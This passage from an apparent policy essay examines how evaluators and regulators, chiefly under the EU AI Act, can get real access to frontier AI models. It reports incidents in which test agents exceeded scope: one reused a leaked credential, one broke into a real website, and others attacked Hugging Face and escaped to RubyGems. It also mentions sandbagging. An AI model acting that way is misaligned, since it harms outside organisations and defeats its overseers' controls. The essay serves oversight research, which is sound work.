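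Every researcher loses access when a provider withdraws a model. If the original team saved its transcripts, others can still score the answers again or look for mistakes, but they can't ask a follow-up question or test whether a small change to the prompt would have reversed the result. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider continued access to older versions important for replication. Anthropic's invitation to apply for access to three retired models partly meets this need, but Anthropic decides which applicants are accepted.

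### The security objection

Companies have good reasons to limit deeper access. Log-probabilities can reveal the width of a model's hidden layers, and activations and gradients can reveal much more. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model or leak a list of weaknesses in the company's filters. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expects tighter security to make outside access even harder.

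In summer 2026, tests with reduced safeguards went wrong at two evaluators. One was UK AISI, which gave agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, but didn't tell them which uses were allowed. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, the model reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view. The tests began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

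The other evaluator was Irregular, a cybersecurity company. It told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, so a model broke into that website.

These incidents are a strong reason to improve containment, but they give little reason to withhold activations or log-probabilities. Nobody stole a model, and neither evaluator needed access to a model's internals for the tests that went wrong. OpenAI's own staff had made a comparable mistake that month with agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it handles outside tests, including internet access, credentials and when to stop a test.

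### Studying the internals without taking them away

Shevlane proposes that researchers submit code and receive only the results, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. For example, a researcher could submit a probe for deception and get back one score for each of 10,000 conversations.

A limit on the size of the results would make it very hard to steal the weights this way. A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so copying it at one megabyte a day would take about 550 years. The same limit would let a researcher take away only about 60 hidden vectors of 8,192 numbers a day, so nearly all the analysis would have to happen on the provider's systems. The limit would do little to protect small secrets, such as a system prompt or a description of a filter's weakness, because they would fit easily into one day's results.

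The researcher also has to trust that the provider ran the code on the right model. A *secure enclave*, a protected area on a chip used in attested hardware, could prove this. It could also keep the researcher from seeing the weights and the provider from seeing the test questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that these tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at once.

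Outside researchers can work on the company's premises without any new technology. Other industries already use supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and staff screening, and METR spent six days at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly. However, on-site work takes up a lot of the company's staff time and would be impractical for hundreds of academic groups.

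As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. There also seems to be no published estimate of what doing so would cost. The sandbagging contest gives a rough idea of the labour. Its investigators spent 240 hours on five models, or about six working weeks for one person, and misjudged three of them.

OpenAI tried another approach with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It did the adversarial fine-tuning itself, then had outsiders review its methods and results over several weeks. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and expertise to train on that scale.

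That is a fair reason for the largest experiments, but much smaller ones can also be useful. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only a few demonstrations, and Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples. OpenAI has given outside evaluators fine-tuning access before, and providers have run fine-tuning endpoints for years. A vetted evaluator could send 100 examples and a test, and the provider could return the model's scores from before and after training without weights leaving its servers. This looks like the best first pilot because fine-tuning has better evidence behind it than reading activations and carries less risk of theft.

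## What gives regulators a real check on providers

A vetted researcher can fine-tune a closed model only if its provider agrees. A regulator may be able to insist, but a legal right to look is worth little if the company decides what there is to look at. Five questions help to tell real access from a guided tour:

- Can the regulator choose the questions?
- Does the access reach the system that people actually use?
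- Does the regulator see evidence that the provider did not select?
- Can it verify that evidence?
- Can it act on what it finds, in time to matter?

The table applies these tests to five forms of access. The last column assumes that the law lets the regulator order changes, because no form of access gives the regulator that power by itself.

| Form of access | Chooses the questions | Reaches the system in use | Sees unselected evidence | Can verify it | Can act in time |
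|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | Yes, within the terms of use | Yes, for released products | Only its own test results | By repeating tests, though not which model answered | Only after release |
| Special evaluation endpoint | Yes | Not necessarily | Only its own test results | By comparison with a customer account | Yes, if access comes early |
| Logs on demand | Only about what somebody recorded | Yes | If the regulator draws the sample | Against a second set of records | Usually after the harm |
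| Inspectors inside the company | Yes | Yes, including internal models | If they can search freely | Against systems, records and staff | Yes |
| Copy of the weights | Yes | Only part of it | The model's internals, but no company records | If a hash links the copy to the model in use | Yes, if access comes early |

The great advantage of an ordinary account is that the provider doesn't know who is asking. On an evaluation endpoint, the provider knows that every request comes from the regulator and could serve a more cautious model. The regulator can check for this by sending the same questions through both. Suppose the model on the evaluation endpoint gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the one customers use does so 5% of the time. Sending about 280 questions through each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

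Logs need a similar check. METR, for example, traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. If a company had withheld the sources of 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one untraceable message.

A copy of a model's weights leaves out the system prompt, filters, tools and routing, and it doesn't show what the company's staff knew or decided, so it gives a regulator less than it may seem to. It is mainly useful for training the model and reading its activations, and a regulator could do both on the provider's own machines without a copy.

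Inspectors come closest to meeting every criterion. When OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network scanning to its test agents on 27 June 2026, they let the test continue. A regulator could not have learned of that decision from a customer account or a copy of the weights, but an inspector with access to the security alerts could have. Several people at OpenAI already knew about the alert, though, so an inspector without the power to stop the test would only have been one more person who knew. The best combination seems to be inspectors who can order a pause, backed by anonymous customer accounts. Neither requires the weights to leave the company.

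### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such access into a legal power. Its AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sets heavier duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

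| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, appoint experts and demand access | Information under Article 91 was insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
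| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

To check whether a company complies, the Commission has to ask for information before it can evaluate the model. The text of Article 92 published by the European Commission also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The words "in particular" leave room for evaluations without an alert. For either kind of evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

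Under Article 93, the Commission can't require a provider to reduce a systemic risk without first evaluating the model, however worrying the provider's own documents are. The article doesn't require an evaluation for a recall, but a provider would surely challenge a recall ordered without any testing.

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnovers below €500 million. Refusing access or information, or supplying misleading information, is itself an offence, so a company can't avoid a fine by keeping the Commission from finding other violations.

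### How far access can go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", a phrase that a company could have read narrowly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more explicit.

| Access the Commission may require | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| An API | How the model answers |
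| Internal access, including everything the provider's employees have | How staff use versions that customers never receive |
| Source code | What the filters and routing should do |
| Weights | Whether the model has hidden abilities |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Whether customers get the model under test |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during an interaction | How an answer depends on hidden instructions or internal values |

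Under the regulation, access may include employee-level access "but is not limited to" it. The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, so a provider could object to handing over weights for a test that needs only an API. But the provider must not impose constraints, technical or otherwise, that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. For example, a rate limit can impede a large test by stretching it over several weeks. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and volume in advance.

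The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's work, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But people also use monitoring to notice when a test is going wrong, as UK AISI did in July. If the Commission tests an agent with the provider's logs switched off, it will need its own monitoring that is at least as good.

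The Commission sets a time limit for giving access in each decision, since the regulation has no standard number of days, and the provider must comply without undue delay. A provider can ask for an extension before the limit expires, and the Commission must then consider whether the extra time would harm its investigation. This flexibility is sensible, because opening an API account takes minutes, while arranging safe access to weights could take weeks.

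The Commission has longer to impose fines, generally five years from the offence. Each formal step, such as a request for access, restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court. But the regulation does not generally require providers to preserve models or records in the meantime, so a provider might retire a model and delete the ordinary abuse logs long before an investigator asks for them. Requiring a provider to keep the exact model version and the relevant records once it knows of a serious incident would cost little and close much of this gap.

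In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before completing a full case. These may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs evidence that at first sight shows an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

### Protection for secrets and for the accused

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can challenge the expert's independence. Experts must also have suitable security procedures, or access to them, and commit to confidentiality.

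These checks could exclude some of the best candidates. METR, for example, accepted free computing credit from OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation, and most evaluators with experience of unreleased models gained that experience through contracts with the companies that build them. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider such ties, but they don't automatically disqualify a candidate. That seems right, provided the Commission publishes the ties.

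If the Commission decides to pursue a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also see the evidence, but because some of it may contain a competitor's secrets, only named lawyers and experts from outside the company can read the unredacted file. A company that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim for each document. If the Commission plans to disclose the information anyway, the company gets at least a week to object first.

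Most of these protections concern documents. Beyond the general duties of confidentiality, the European Commission's regulation doesn't specify where a copy of a model's weights would be kept or what level of security it would need. Each decision would have to specify both.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions searching a company's offices or interviewing its staff. Employee-level access might include internal chat channels and security alerts, but the power is to access a *model*, and a provider could argue that it covers nothing else. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large services, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as one of them. However, that law doesn't regulate how developers build or train models, according to research by Lena-Maria Böswald that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI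 Act Newsletter #112*. Böswald recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

### Whether the powers cover models in testing

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this exemption as the main legal uncertainty in the case.

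The European Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. On this reading, letting a test agent attack another company could be a failure of risk assessment even if no customer ever uses that agent.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. There is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that has interacted with real systems but never reached the market.

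The attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. The argument for an exemption is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on sale and OpenAI's duties for it had begun. If the exemption fully covers internal models, companies could keep their most capable systems outside the Commission's oversight by using them only internally. That would be a serious gap in the law, because companies first use their strongest models in their own research. The clearest solution would be an amendment stating that the exemption ends when a test affects someone else's system.

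### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

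The Commission soon spoke more sharply in public. On 11 September, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

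By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January. If the Commission finds these replies insufficient too, it will have met the Act's condition for evaluating compliance under Article 92. It doesn't seem to have announced any such evaluation so far, so the strongest access powers anywhere remain untested.

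Another basic weakness of the requests is that a regulator can hardly ask about an incident it has never heard of. A tip from an employee might therefore be more useful than another questionnaire. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an accident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office has since set up a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models.

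Staffing also limits what the AI Office can check. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The New York Times counted about 40 in the office's AI safety unit in September. If each evaluation took six people three months, a unit of 36 could complete 24 a year with no other work, but it also has to read the answers from dozens of companies. The Scientific Panel can help by raising alerts, although it held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

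### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Much of the routine checking in the EU therefore falls to evaluators that providers themselves choose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they meet the Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter commits them to using qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

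After release, signatories should also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They shouldn't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow reasonable rules. A researcher worried about losing an account is much better off under these commitments than under an ordinary customer's terms of use.

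But the company still chooses the evaluators and judges whether an exception applies. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about things such as computing power and test results. The Commission could start by testing a few models itself and comparing its results with those of the companies' evaluators. If an evaluator repeatedly missed problems that the Commission found, customers and other regulators would want to know.

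Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers restricting a model's sale one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider could respond by switching to a different model. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and possibly requiring them to restrict internet access until they have fixed a safety problem. This would be more useful than a recall for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, since the internal model had no customers.

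### The United States and Britain

American regulators have no comparable general right of access to frontier models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the government institute now called CAISI. The agreements have produced technical work, but they depend on the companies' consent.

In September 2026, companies signed a broader set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled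 what they should check, and each company will have hired its own auditor.

State laws are binding but mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law explicitly covers some of the internal use whose legal status is disputed in Europe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law gives the state a general right to test a model.

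A state can still get evidence through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A court could order OpenAI to produce internal records, as one did in the New York Times case. But such orders come long after the event and cover only records relevant to the lawsuit.

Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

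| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main limitation as a check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Harm can occur before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

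The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the five tests, because evaluators inside a company could follow an internal model from training onwards. But eighteen months is a long wait when a new model can be obsolete in less than a year.

Britain relies on voluntary access. UK AISI has no statutory right to enter a company or delay a release, yet companies have let it test models with some safeguards switched off. Engineers may speak more freely when their answers can't lead to a fine, but a company can shorten or decline the next visit. The EU tries to combine voluntary and compulsory access by allowing a "structured dialogue" before the Commission demands access, so that a company can cooperate informally while knowing that the formal power exists.

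### How much confidence an audit can justify

Terms such as "outside auditor" can cover anything from a two-day document review to months of work inside a company. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues would let people who read only an audit's conclusion see the difference.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Recommendation or status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
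| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less on the company's word, across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

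METR's Hugging Face investigation had some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal transcripts, but its scope was much narrower. Under the White House accord, a company could fulfill its promise to hire an auditor by commissioning work at AAL-1 or even below. A rule that names the required level would be much harder to satisfy with a superficial audit.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one fails. For example, a finding about how Fable 5 handled blocked biology requests should have lapsed when Anthropic changed the model that answered them. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automated monitoring of its API and new checks after a major release or serious incident.

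The EU's regulation could support something similar. It has a provision on providers sharing information in real time or near real time, and the Commission sets how they share it and for how long. A continuous feed of model versions and safety alerts would let the AI Office see when an earlier evaluation no longer applied, without including customers' conversations.

### Cost, leaks, capture and scarce staff

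Companies will object to the cost. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit and many hours of OpenAI's time. A large provider can easily manage this, but it could be a heavy burden for a small European developer. The best answer is to reserve the deepest access for the few companies with the most capable models and for cases where something has already gone wrong. The EU partly does this by limiting its heavier duties to models with systemic risk.

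Leaks are a more serious worry. A regulator that collected the weights of several leading models would become a very attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a single breach could undo every company's security. This is a strong argument against taking copies but a weak one against access in general, because inspectors can test the model on the provider's machines and leave with only their results. Auditors in other industries routinely handle sensitive information under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors, potential buyers and product testing laboratories as examples. The Commission should ask for a copy of the weights only if it can show that no test on the provider's systems would answer its question.

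*Capture* is the tendency of people who oversee an industry to adopt its point of view or depend on its money. Inspectors who spend every day at one company will make friends there and may hope for a job. An auditor paid by the company can lose the contract by writing a harsh report. To reduce these pressures, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want the auditors to be supervised by a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

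These measures would help, but who pays the auditors matters most. Companies could pay into a common fund that covers the audits, and a regulator could assign the auditors. An auditor would have less reason to please a company that can't hire or dismiss it. Rotating inspectors between companies would reduce personal ties, but each new inspector would need time to learn the systems and would arrive knowing a competitor's secrets.

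The shortage of staff is the hardest objection to answer, because the people who can run these tests are the ones AI companies most want to hire. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more resources and technical expertise. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

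A small team can also achieve more by making its checks unpredictable. If the Commission examined one release in five at random, a provider that misrepresented every model would have an 89% chance of facing at least one check within ten releases. Each check would have to be thorough enough to find the deception, which favors a few deep evaluations over many shallow ones. The Commission could start random checks without a new law, at least for models with systemic risk, because Article 92 does not require an alert or an accident before it investigates.
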